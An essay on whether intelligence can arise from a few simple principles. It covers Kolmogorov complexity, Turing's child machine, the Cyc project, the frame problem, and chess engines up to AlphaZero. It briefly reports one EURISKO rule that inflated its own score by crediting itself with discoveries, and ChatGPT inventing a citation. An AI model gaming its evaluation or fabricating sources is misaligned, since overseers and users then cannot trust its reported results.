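# Can intelligence be grown from a few principles instead of written as rules?

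## The question and what "simple" can mean

General intelligence is the ability to learn and reason across many kinds of problems. Researchers disagree about how much a designer would have to build into a machine to produce it. Some expect a few principles to be enough, because a short learning procedure would develop the rest given enough experience. Others expect intelligence to consist of many separate mechanisms, each of which someone would have to discover and build. The first view is the hypothesis of a simple core of intelligence. Evidence about it comes from computer science, mathematics and biology.

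In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his 2015 textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, the physicist and science writer Michael Nielsen asks whether a simple set of principles can explain intelligence. He then asks, more concretely, whether there is a simple algorithm for it, meaning a step-by-step procedure that a computer could follow. By intelligence he means abilities that match or exceed human thinking, so he takes the question to be about an algorithm that thinks in much the same way as the human brain, though he grants that other forms of intelligence may exist.

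Nielsen presents the opposing view through Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. Minsky held that the mind is a large society of small and very different processes, and that its power comes from "our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle". As evidence, he pointed to the brain's hundreds of regions, many of which differ in structure and function. Nielsen correctly replies that different parts can still arise from common principles, but this shows only that such principles are possible. The hypothesis still has defenders. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) cites evidence that all forms of intelligence, from early primitive life to modern science, "share a common set of principles and mechanisms".

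### Writing a mind or growing one

There are two broad ways to build a thinking machine. In the first, called symbolic AI, people write down what the machine should know and how it should reason, usually as logical sentences or if-then rules. In the second, people write only a learning algorithm, not each part of the finished system. The algorithm changes the system's adjustable numbers (its parameters) in response to data or reward.

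Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, compared writing an intelligent program by hand with educating a simpler one. He did so in the paper that introduced his imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. Turing (1950) doubted that playing the game well would take more than a billion binary digits of storage. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people could write the whole program in fifty years, provided that "nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He wanted a faster method, and suggested writing a program that imitates a child's mind instead of an adult's and then educating it. He hoped that the child's brain resembled a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the program would be easy to write.

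A small program might still be hard to find and need a great deal of teaching. Turing assumed that educating the child machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. He also expected the first child machine to be a poor one, so an experimenter would have to try many and keep the changes that helped. He likened this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection, and hoped it would go faster because an experimenter can trace a weakness to its cause. Teaching has a limit too, he argued, if the teacher can only reward and punish. Such a teacher conveys no more information than the number of rewards and punishments, so the pupil needs some other channel, such as a language.

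He also foresaw that the teacher would often know little about what was going on inside the pupil. A programmer doing ordinary computation, by contrast, aims for a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

How much to build in is a matter of degree. Turing considered a child machine with a complete system of logic built in. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses a small example to show that a wholly blank learner is impossible. A learner must guess a function that sends each number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. It has seen 4 go to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0. But about 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and they divide equally among the nineteen possible answers for 0. Only a preference the learner already had, called its inductive bias, can favour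 one answer.

In practice, people disagree about how much more than this minimum to supply. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of learning from reward, argued in a 2019 essay that "building in how we think we think" fails in the long run. Ebtekar and colleagues cite one of his examples, computer vision. Neural networks with a few general assumptions built in, such as applying the same pattern detector everywhere in an image, greatly outperformed programs that relied on visual features designed by people. Methods with even weaker built-in assumptions have since largely replaced those networks.

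### Bits and shortest programs

To say how much a designer puts in, one needs a unit. A bit is a single 0 or 1, enough to answer one yes-or-no question. The description length of a thing is the number of bits it takes to write the thing down in a stated language. Its Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it and then stops:

K(x) = the smallest length, in bits, of any program that prints x and halts.

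The measure is named after the Soviet mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, though Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin arrived at it independently in the same decade.

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, use a string of 10,000 ones as an example. Written out, it takes 10,000 bits. A one-line program also produces it:

`for i := 1 to 10000; print 1`

The line has 28 characters, or 224 bits at the usual eight bits per character. To print a million ones, the program needs two more zeros, or 16 more bits, while the output becomes a hundred times longer.

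Most strings can't be shortened much, because there are too few short programs. Fewer than 2^m programs are shorter than m bits, and each prints at most one string. So of all strings of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. A record of coin tosses will almost certainly have no description much shorter than itself.

The choice of programming language affects the count, but only up to a point. Suppose that somebody has the shortest Java program for a string and wants one in LISP, an older language. It is enough to write, in LISP, a translator for Java programs and to attach the Java program to it. The translator has the same length whatever the string is. The two complexities therefore differ by at most a constant C, which depends on the two languages and not on the string:

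|K_LISP(x) − K_Java(x)| ≤ C.

The constant matters less as strings get longer, but it can matter a great deal for one particular object. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to rig the result by adding a rule to an ordinary language so that one very short program prints a long, patternless string of one's choice. Less artificial cases are common. Ebtekar and colleagues list ever shorter ways to specify *Hamlet*: the full text, a compressed file, a command that downloads it, and the words "Text of Hamlet" for a reader who knows the play by heart. Each shorter version relies on the reader already having more. A claim that intelligence has a short program therefore means little until we specify the language and everything the program can use.

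Producing a short program for something proves that one exists, but proving that none exists is usually harder. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) sets out a theorem of Chaitin's that explains why. For any fixed set of axioms, there is a level of complexity that no particular string can be proved to exceed, although all but finitely many strings do exceed it. If such proofs existed, a short program could search through all possible proofs, stop at the first one showing that a string has very high complexity, and print that string. The string would then have a short program, which contradicts the proof. Years of failure to find a short program are evidence that there is none, but they seldom lead to a proof.

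### Four things people mean by "simple"

Length is only one kind of simplicity. Gell-Mann and Lloyd (2004), in *Effective Complexity*, thought it would take "a great many different concepts" to cover what people mean by complexity and its opposite. In arguments about intelligence, people who call a design "simple" usually conflate four claims, any of which can be true while the other three are false: that the design is short, that people can understand it, that it is easy to find, and that it needs little computing power to run.

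A short design can still be hard to find, run and understand. A Turing machine is a minimal computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a table of instructions. With six internal states and two symbols, the table has twelve entries of three characters each. The busy beaver problem is to find the machine of a given size that runs longest before it stops. According to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* page, the search among six-state machines goes back at least to 1964, and a contributor known as mxdys found the current record holder only in June 2025. It runs for more steps than any physical computer could carry out one by one. Another six-state machine, Antihydra, is hard to understand. It appears to run forever, but proving this looks very hard, according to *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025), because the problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, a long-unsolved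 question about whole numbers. In mid-2026 the wiki still listed the six-state problem as unsolved.

A weather service's forecasting program is simple only in the sense that specialists can understand it. They can explain each part, from the physics of air to the treatment of clouds, but the program is very long, took decades to develop and needs a supercomputer.

Being easy to find is the least demanding of the four virtues. Anyone can make a huge neural network by setting its parameters with coin tosses, but the result has no short description, takes a lot of computation to run, and does nothing a person could make sense of. Turing expected that most programs we could put into a machine would also do things we could not make sense of.

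A chess endgame table is simple only in the sense that using it takes little computation. It lists the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left, so a program needs only to look up the position. The tables for seven pieces fill 140 terabytes and took six months to compute on a supercomputer at Moscow State University, as *Pentago is a First Player Win* (2014) reports. Looking up a move also doesn't explain why it is correct, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that the correct moves in such databases can look artificial and counter-intuitive even to people who know the game.

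The endgame tables can also be described very briefly, by the rules of chess plus an instruction to start from finished games and work backwards. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, uses the term depth for the least work needed to get from a nearly shortest description to the result. The tables are deep because producing them from their short description takes a lot of work. Getting the result with less work usually requires a longer description. Multiplication shows the same tradeoff on a small scale. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) estimates that a table for multiplying numbers below 100 takes about 70,000 bits, and the method children learn at school about 800. (The larger products need more bits than that estimate allows, so the real gap is wider.) The school method takes several steps where the table takes one, but it works for numbers of any size.

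Finding a short design can be the hard part. Sunehag considers a test that accepts exactly one string of n bits. Trying the candidates in order can take 2^n tests. When n is 100, that is about 10^30 tests to find a string short enough to fit in a text message. Each bit known in advance halves the search, so its length depends on how many good hints evolution or earlier research has already supplied.

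Learning adds another complication, because the learner and the thing it grows are two different objects. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) discuss AlphaZero, a program that learned board games without human examples. Its learning procedure and the rules of the games are easy to describe, but training produced large networks that play better than any person. By Kolmogorov's measure, those networks contain little information, because a short program will print them if it runs long enough. Finzi and colleagues think his measure misses most of what the system learned, and they propose a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data.

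AlphaZero generated its own data, but a system that learns from a library relies on data it did not generate. Grünwald and Vitányi define complexity as the length of the program together with its input, so the library's length counts toward the complexity of the trained system. The system has a short description only for someone who already has the library.

### The argument from earlier sciences

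Nielsen relies on the history of science as well as on an estimate from the genomes of humans and chimpanzees. In the sixteenth century, people saw stars that moved regularly, planets that wandered, and comets that seemed to come from nowhere. Newton's theory of gravitation later explained all of these, along with the tides and the flight of projectiles, though Nielsen writes that only a "foolish optimist" would have expected one small set of principles to cover everything in the sky. Mendeleev's periodic table brought order to the many chemical substances, and a few rules of quantum mechanics later explained the table. Natural selection explained the variety of living things.

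These cases do show that something can look very complicated and still have a simple explanation. An observer who sees only the output often cannot tell a complicated cause from a simple one that has run for a long time. The complexity of human thought is therefore a weak reason to dismiss a simple algorithm for intelligence, and Nielsen argues for little more than that.

Nielsen's examples are much weaker evidence of how likely such an algorithm is. He picked them because they succeeded, so they don't show how often simple theories fail. For many centuries European physicians traced disease to an imbalance of four bodily fluids. That theory was about as simple as Newton's, and it was wrong; medicine now deals with thousands of conditions that have many different causes. A fair estimate would have to count the failures too, and there is no agreed way to list them.

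The three successes are also simple in different ways. The law of gravitation lets us predict a planet's position accurately with little computation. The rules of quantum mechanics fit on a page, but calculating the behaviour of a large molecule from them takes a great deal of computation. Natural selection is the closest parallel to a learning algorithm, and it is the least encouraging about the resources required. A person can grasp the principle in an afternoon without knowing how to build a beetle, and evolution needed billions of years and a planet full of organisms to produce one.

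Nielsen admits to a "prejudice" in favour of a simple algorithm, though he calls the evidence inconclusive. His main reason is that optimists try things, and so discover more than pessimists whose views may be better justified. This is a reason to work on the idea, but it does not make the idea more likely to be true. He rejects the most optimistic version of the idea. He does not believe that anyone will ever find a really short program for artificial intelligence (up to a thousand lines of code) or an easily described neural network that would do the job. He still recommends acting as though one existed, because the search may teach researchers enough to write a longer program.

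At forty characters a line, a thousand lines come to about 320,000 bits, roughly a three-thousandth of the billion digits that Turing allowed for a finished mind. Nielsen leaves the language open, naming Python, C and Lisp as equally good, but the choice matters at this scale. The standard Python interpreter is itself a program of hundreds of thousands of lines, and a single line of Python can call a library that took other people years to write. Whether a program falls under Nielsen's limit therefore depends on whether the interpreter, the libraries and the data it learns from count as part of the program.

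## Cyc: writing common sense by hand

Turing's sixty people working for fifty years would put in 3,000 person-years. The project that has come closest to that total is Cyc (from "encyclopedia"), an attempt to write down everyday human knowledge as logical statements that a computer can reason with. The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and led it until he died in 2023.

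Lenat had first tried something closer to Turing's child machine. His 1976 doctoral program, the Automated Mathematician, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb for finding interesting new concepts. According to Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), a critical history based on archival research, the program reached ideas such as prime numbers and then stopped finding interesting ones. Lenat estimated that it could make about as many interesting discoveries as it had rules of thumb, and it had no way to find new rules. His next program, EURISKO, could invent rules, but it stalled too. One rule it invented got a nearly perfect score by listing itself as a discoverer whenever the program made a valuable conjecture.

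Lenat concluded that a program can learn only things close to the knowledge it already contains, so people would have to supply a large stock of knowledge first. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) argued that expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists in a narrow field, also lacked this knowledge. They often did well on problems their builders had foreseen but failed absurdly on others. Liu mentions one that diagnosed a rusty car with measles because the user had reported reddish spots.

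The plan was to encode about 400 articles, one of each type, from a desk encyclopedia of some 30,000, and then encode the rest. Most articles were a paragraph long, and a paragraph would take one person about a day, so the whole job would take about 150 person-years. After that, Cyc was supposed to read on its own and eventually run experiments.

The team soon found that the facts the articles left out mattered more than the articles themselves, so it began writing those facts down. To make sense of "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened," for example, a reader has to supply the facts that Wellington was still alive, that news of famous people travels, and that somebody can care about the death of an enemy. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives further examples: you have to be awake to eat, you cannot remember events that have not happened yet, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump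 of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

### One inference, step by step

Shortly before his death Lenat wrote a defence of the project with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, work through an everyday case. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Cyc needs six general statements to answer:

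- People love their children.
- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- Someone who sees an event knows who is acting and what they are doing.
- Taking one's first step is a significant accomplishment.
- Finding out that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy.
- When something makes you happy, you smile.

Each has a logical form. The statement about loving one's children becomes

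(∀x)(∀y) ((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y)),

where ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". In words, every person loves anyone they are a parent of.

The program assumes that the person is not smiling and looks for a contradiction. The girl is the person's daughter, so she is their child and someone they love. The person saw her walk, so they know that she walked. She had never walked before, so this was a significant accomplishment. The person is therefore happy, and so they are smiling, which contradicts the assumption. The program keeps the whole chain of reasoning and can print it when a user asks why.

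Now suppose that the girl is walking towards an open staircase. All six statements still apply, so the program still concludes that her parent is smiling. Somebody has to add a rule that seeing a loved one in danger causes fear, and another that frightened people rarely smile. To use them, the program also needs rules for working out that a staircase is dangerous to a child who has just begun to walk. A safety gate across the stairs would remove the danger, so somebody would have to add an exception for that too.

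Cyc deals with this by treating almost every statement as true by default. It collects arguments for and against an answer and generally gives more weight to the more specific ones. In an example from Lenat and Marcus, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but most residents of Vitoria speak Basque. If Fred is a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria, Cyc gives more weight to the argument that he speaks Basque. A writer can therefore add an exception without rewriting the general rule.

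The method does not handle exceptions that nobody thought of. Liu recounts that early in the project, Cyc inferred that a bronze statue melted into slag would still be a statue. Its writers had entered that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but not that a statue needs to keep its shape.

At first the team gave every statement a numerical degree of certainty, but they dropped the numbers after a few years. Lenat explains that people did not know the real probabilities and ended up adjusting the fourth or fifth decimal place to make one rule override another. With dozens of people doing this to hundreds of thousands of rules, the scheme became unmanageable.

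### Contexts and specialized reasoners

Even a safe-looking statement depends on circumstances. You can usually see a person's nose but not their heart, though in the dark you can't see the nose, and during heart surgery you can see the heart. Cyc's writers originally put every statement into one pool, but later divided the pool into contexts, called microtheories, each with its own list of assumptions. Jedi can then exist in the *Star Wars* context and not in the real-world context without contradiction. Contexts also make statements shorter, since those in the context for 2023 don't need to begin with "in 2023".

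Lenat and Marcus put the number of Cyc's named contexts at about 10,000, while Liu cites 2010 research that found more than 20,000, some of them fifty levels down in the hierarchy. According to that research, a trained person could need several minutes to choose the right context for a new statement.

Speed was a harder problem. Lenat wanted a language that could express sentences such as "Israel believes the U.S. wanted Arafat to receive the Nobel Peace Prize", with one attitude nested inside another. No procedure can derive every valid conclusion in a logic that rich, and general procedures that derive some of them are very slow. The team gave up on completeness and wrote specialized reasoning modules. One stores every chain of locations in advance, so it can determine whether Austin is in the Milky Way with a single lookup. Another applies the quadratic formula, and another recognizes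 chemical equations that need balancing. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the staff showed its chain of reasoning to human experts, asked how they avoided so many steps, and often turned the answer into a new module.

Cyc had 20 of these modules in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. It kept the general theorem prover as a last resort until the staff noticed that the prover had timed out on over a million queries in a row. Cyc ran slightly faster after they switched it off.

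In a 1991 paper, Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, proposed that enough knowledge would produce intelligence without a sophisticated, still undiscovered control structure. In practice, people had to write Cyc's reasoning by hand as well as its knowledge. Cyc had a short, general procedure for drawing conclusions, but it was useless at Cyc's scale.

General statements did greatly reduce the number of rules needed to record the knowledge itself. The staff would have needed tens of millions of rules to record separately that no moose is a mouse, no mouse is an oak, and so on for the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Instead, they gave Cyc the standard biological classification and added one rule telling it to assume that two groups share no members unless one group falls within the other.

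### What forty years of work produced

Liu reports that Cyc took 2,000 person-years and $200 million to build and holds about 30 million assertions. Lenat and Marcus also give 2,000 person-years, and put the assertions in the "tens of millions". Liu's dollar figure is the person-years multiplied by $100,000, so it doesn't independently confirm the amount of labour.

Cyc took two thirds of the labour Turing expected a hand-written mind to need, and its size is also close to his estimate of a billion bits. Identifying one of 100,000 concepts, roughly the number Cyc had in 1995, takes about 17 bits. An assertion that links three concepts therefore takes about 50 bits, and Cyc's 30 million assertions take about 1.5 billion. This figure is rough because many assertions are longer and the vocabulary grew.

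Some of the other figures are inconsistent. The team once estimated that a rule took 80 minutes to write, including debugging. But 2,000 person-years are about four million working hours, which leaves only eight minutes for each of 30 million assertions, so most entries must have been much easier to write than the estimate assumed. In one Cyc database about terrorism, a lightly trained specialist could enter up to 100 facts an hour. The number of assertions is therefore a poor measure of how much hard-won common sense Cyc contains. Liu's costs per assertion, $5 until 2010 and $0.70 after 2015, are also hard to reconcile with Liu's totals, which average nearly $7 per assertion.

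The number of rules thought necessary for Cyc rose from one million to two million and then to four million, according to WIRED's *CYC-O*, an interview from before 1997. The explanation given was "We drastically underestimated how ambiguous humans are". Another 20 to 40 million items were still to come.

The expected date for Cyc to start learning for itself also slipped. In 1990 Lenat expected it by 1995. In 1995, after a million handwritten statements and a person-century of labour, he had high hopes for the next ten years. In 2001 he forecast that Cyc would hold 100 million assertions by 2007, about as many as a typical person knows. By 2016 he described Cyc as essentially done, and MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that a new company was using it to build a personal assistant. In 2023 people were still checking each statement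 by hand before adding it to Cyc.

Cyc did find paying users. Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* lists the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic among them, and quotes a former team member who credits Cyc with techniques that others now use widely. The best sign that its general knowledge was useful comes from the Cleveland project, which helped doctors search patient records. Lenat said the staff had to write 120,000 new assertions for it, but 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer queries were already in the system. Nobody outside the company could check this. Marcus himself, writing with the computer scientist Ernest Davis in 2015, complained that outsiders could hardly tell what Cyc had achieved, because its builders had never published a systematic evaluation.

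### A narrow field: XCON

Rules worked much better where the subject had clear limits. In 1980, Digital Equipment Corporation began using an expert system called XCON to check customers' computer orders and work out how the parts should fit together. It had to detect, for instance, that an order lacked a cable or that a cabinet had no room for another component. Liu cites savings of $40 million a year. At that rate, XCON would have saved as much in five years as Cyc spent in forty.

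The task suited rules. A catalogue listed every part, engineers had already written down how the parts connected, and mistakes showed up when somebody tried to assemble the machine. Even so, the rules took a lot of work to maintain. The computer scientists Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported in 1987 that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years, that about half of them changed every year, or about twelve every working day, and that changing them was getting harder. Some of this work was unavoidable because the company kept bringing out new products, and the savings easily paid for it. A project about everyday life has no parts catalogue to work from, and no single customer who would save $40 million if the rules were right.

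### The argument that rules must fail

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had predicted trouble long before Cyc, in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. The logicians of artificial intelligence had found a difficulty of their own three years earlier, the frame problem, which is how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged. Put together, the objections make an argument with four premises:

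1. Much of what people know is tacit. They can use it without being able to state it.
2. Rules about everyday life have exceptions, the exceptions have exceptions, and the list never ends.
3. Rules interact, so each new rule can upset conclusions that depend on the old ones, and upkeep eventually takes all the effort.
4. The symbols in the rules have no tie to perception or action, so the machine has nothing but other symbols to give them meaning.

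Therefore no team can produce general intelligence by writing rules.

Knowledge can be tacit in two ways. Some goes unsaid because it is too obvious, such as the fact that people sleep lying down. Cyc's writers were good at finding this kind by going through ordinary texts and asking what each text's writer had taken for granted. For example, a reader of "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet" has to know that horses have heads and barns do not. Other knowledge is hard to put into words at all, and Cyc had no solution to this problem. Dreyfus had skills in mind, and thought that experts who recite rules are only recalling what they were taught as beginners. Lenat and Marcus partly concede this point when they doubt that English can express what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener.

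Dreyfus took a logical point about exceptions from Ludwig Wittgenstein, that a rule does not determine when to apply it. If a second rule determines that, something must determine when to apply the second rule, and so on without end. Cyc stops the regress by acting on the best argument it has found so far, but that argument may still be a bad one, as happened with the statue.

Lenat and colleagues proposed a way to test whether the exceptions ever run out. In 1985 each new encyclopedia article required dozens of new common-sense entries. They predicted that after a few thousand articles the number would fall to about one entry for every ten articles, and wrote that if it didn't fall, that would also be an interesting finding about common sense. It would have been a good test, but the project changed direction before completing it. Liu finds that the total number of assertions doubled about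 every six years, with no sign of levelling off. This doesn't settle whether the common-sense exceptions run out, because many of the later entries concerned customers' special fields.

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. In ordinary logic, a programmer has to state what an action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. For example, someone has to add the statement that painting a block does not move it. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, a programmer may need up to 100,000 statements about what stays the same, so at first the rules seem bound to multiply out of control.

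The obvious remedy is a default rule that things stay as they are unless something changes them. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott showed in 1987 how this can go wrong. In their example, somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. The program should conclude that the gun stayed loaded and the man died. But the default applies to the man's staying alive just as much as to the gun's staying loaded, so the logic also allows the gun to become unloaded during the wait, without any cause, and the man to survive.

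In 1991 Raymond Reiter published a solution that covers many cases. For each property, the programmer writes one statement that lists everything that can change it. For a lamp:

the lamp is on after an action ⇔ the action turned it on, or it was already on and the action did not turn it off.

A thousand properties now need about a thousand statements instead of a hundred thousand. The frame problem in its original, technical form is therefore no reason to think that rules must fail. But somebody still has to complete the lists by remembering things like power cuts and burnt-out bulbs. A program must also find the few facts, among millions, that matter to the case at hand. Cyc's contexts narrow that search, but only because people divided up the facts beforehand.

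XCON supports the premise about interaction, and Cyc's builders took it seriously. A tool warned writers when a new statement appeared to contradict an old one, and the builders used contexts to keep many conflicting statements apart. Large numbers of people were still hard to coordinate, and Lenat and Marcus report that total output generally fell when the company tried bigger teams.

The premise about perception has fared worst. Dreyfus held that human understanding depends on having a body, with its needs and skills. Lenat dismissed this as "mystical worship of physical embodiment". Language models trained only on text have since answered many everyday questions correctly. They have no more contact with cats or staircases than Cyc had, so the lack of such contact cannot be what kept Cyc from understanding ordinary English. Physical contact may still matter for skills such as using a can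 opener.

### Why Cyc fell short

Cyc's forty-year record is real evidence that people cannot write a formal procedure for common sense statement by statement, in terms they understand, though it comes from one project with one design. It does not show that explicit rules are incapable of common sense. A trained language model has a good deal of common sense, and it is itself a program that does arithmetic on a long, fixed list of numbers, following a rule at every step.

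The project may have been too small, but that explanation is hard to refute because estimates of how many assertions Cyc needed kept changing. Around 1990 the team estimated that a million assertions covered 0.1% of common sense, and that Cyc would start to learn somewhere between 10% and 50%, which puts the threshold at 100 million assertions or more. Cyc reached less than a third of the 100 million that Lenat had forecast for 2007. At other times Lenat put the threshold at one million or ten million, and Cyc passed both without beginning to learn. The experience with bigger teams also suggests that more money would not have sped up the work in proportion.

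The management did some harm. The company kept most of the system secret, so outsiders couldn't find its faults or build on it, and Cyc never competed on public tests. Liu also quotes anonymous former employees who remember programmers hand-coding answers that Lenat believed Cyc had derived from general principles. Liu treats these stories as unverified. If they are true, Lenat lacked evidence that might have changed his mind.

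The best-supported explanation is that learning turned out to need far less human labour. In 1995 Lenat used a pair of sentences to show why hand-written knowledge had to come first. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Lenat wrote that statistics could not resolve such questions. Such pairs later became a standard test, the Winograd schema challenge, and by 2019 language models were scoring above 90% on it. This refuted Lenat's specific claim, though Davis and Marcus, who co-wrote a 2023 review of the episode, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, did not think that passing the test proved general common sense.

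Learning was also expensive. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training the GPT-4 language model had cost more than $100 million, which is more than half of what Cyc spent in its whole history. But learning saves developers the work of stating each piece of knowledge. Millions of people had already done much of that work, unpaid and for other reasons, when they wrote the text that the models learn from.

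Cyc's troubles do not show that a short learning procedure is enough. The Automated Mathematician and EURISKO were small programs meant to develop their own knowledge, and they stopped making progress much sooner than Cyc did. A critic of hand-written rules still has to say how much structure a successful learner needs at the start.

### Joining rules to language models

By 2023 Lenat no longer presented Cyc as a complete alternative to learning. He and Marcus argued that language models produce plausible text with no guarantee that it is true, and that a trustworthy system also needs explicit knowledge and reasoning that people can inspect. A doctor who asked ChatGPT for a source received a convincing reference to a journal article that did not exist. Another answer stated that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then that nobody could know whether he dies during the play.

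Lenat and Marcus suggested several ways of combining Cyc with language models. Cyc could check a model's statements and reject those that contradict common sense. It could also produce training data for future models by generating millions or billions of truths too obvious for anyone to write down, such as that people believe cats can breathe. The language model could translate English into Cyc's logical language. When they tried this with GPT-3, on a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date, the result looked almost right, except that it represented the date as the thing touching the object. They hoped that Cyc could repair such errors. The proposal abandoned much of the original plan, since the kind of system that Lenat had dismissed for decades would now do the reading.

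Their most persuasive example comes from medicine. Researchers had statistical links between patients' mutations and their diseases, but many of the links were spurious. For each link, Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain it. In one case, the chain ran about ten steps from a mutation to early osteoporosis. It also implied that the patient would have slightly raised vitamin D levels, which the researchers could check in the records but would not have known to look for from the correlation alone.

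Cyc has not become the standard reasoner to pair with language models. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) accepts much of Lenat and Marcus's argument but proposes a different reasoner, noting that Cyc is proprietary and complex and had a lukewarm reception outside the company. The leading models of 2026 also rarely make mistakes as crude as those of 2023, such as the one about Romeo.

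Other hybrids are in everyday use by 2026. Language models write and run programs, query databases, and produce mathematical proofs that a formal checker verifies. These systems use hand-written rules for exact subjects, where a few pages of definitions can determine whether an answer is right, and get their common sense from training. Lenat and Marcus had hoped that rules would supply common sense too.

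## Chess and Go: hand-written evaluation against learned play

There was no agreed way to measure how much common sense Cyc had. Methods are much easier to compare in board games. The rules of chess stayed the same while programmers tried different methods, and any two programs can play a match. Elo ratings, which human players also use, put the results on one scale. A program rated 100 points above its opponent should score about 64%, with a draw counting as half a win.

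### Deep Blue

In 1997 IBM's chess machine Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Like other strong chess programs of its time, it combined a search through possible moves with an evaluation function, a formula that scores a position without looking further ahead.

The program lists its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those replies, and so on to some depth. It scores the positions at the end and works backwards, assuming that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program and that the program will choose its own best move. It can skip much of this search. Suppose move A guarantees the program at least +0.5, and the first reply it examines to move B leaves it at −1. Move B cannot be worth more than −1, so the other replies to B don't matter. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, saves a great deal of work without making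 the chosen move any worse.

A basic evaluation function counts a pawn as 1 and a queen as 9, then adjusts for other features. If White is a pawn ahead (+1) but has an exposed king (−0.6) and a badly placed knight (−0.3), the score is +0.1. Deep Blue's function had about 8,000 features. Its designers wanted to include every term they could find in chess books, plus terms for the known weaknesses of computer players. Grandmasters helped them improve the function. The machine used 480 special chips and examined up to 200 million positions a second.

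*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), written by the machine's builders, credits the victory to several things, including the search chip, the parallel hardware and the complex evaluation function. The match therefore cannot show how much of the victory came from expert knowledge and how much from computing power.

Programmers kept refining this design for two decades. By 2016 the leading program was Stockfish, a free program developed by volunteers. Its evaluation function still added up features that people had chosen, such as pawn structure, king safety and possession of both bishops. Other hand-written rules determined which lines of play the search followed further and which it dropped.

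The same approach failed at Go, where two players surround territory by placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A stone's value depends on the stones around it. According to *Learning to Play*, the game is so subtle that nobody managed to write successful rules of thumb for it.

### How AlphaZero learns

The company DeepMind solved this problem by having a neural network learn to evaluate Go positions. Its first version, AlphaGo, began with records of human games. AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, used none and became stronger. Two months later Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, presented AlphaZero, which applied almost the same procedure to chess and to shogi, or Japanese chess. The procedure repeats four steps:

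1. **Guess.** A network with parameters θ reads a position s and outputs two things, (p, v) = f_θ(s). The list p gives each move a probability. The number v predicts the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. **Search.** The program runs 800 simulations from the current position. Each one follows a line of play until it reaches a new position, which the network then evaluates. Along the way the program prefers moves that the network thinks likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has seldom tried. The share of simulations that went to each move forms a second list of probabilities, π.
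3. **Play.** The program draws its move at random according to π. It plays both sides this way until the game ends with a result z, which is −1, 0 or +1.
4. **Adjust.** The program changes θ slightly to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is large when the network predicted the wrong result. If it valued a position at 0.2 and the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. The second term is large when the network gave a low probability to a move that the search favoured. Suppose the network gives a knight move 10%, but the search finds that it leads to good positions and uses 480 of its 800 simulations there. The move's share in π is then 60%, and it adds −0.6 × log 0.1, about 1.38, to the loss. Raising the network's probability to 60% would cut that to about 0.31. The last term penalizes large parameters, which makes the network less likely to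 fit chance patterns in the data.

The search usually chooses better moves than the network's first guess because it looks ahead. The network learns to predict the search's choices, which gives the next search a better starting point. It also learns from the results of finished games, which the actual rules determine. At first the network's parameters θ are random and the play is terrible, but games still sometimes end in checkmate, and the network can learn from those results.

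The chess version of AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialized chips to generate the games and 64 more to train the network. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games and drew the other 72. It examined only 80,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 70 million, so it must have been far better at choosing which ones to examine. The shogi version won 90 of 100 games against Elmo, the champion shogi program, and the Go version won 60 of 100 against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days.

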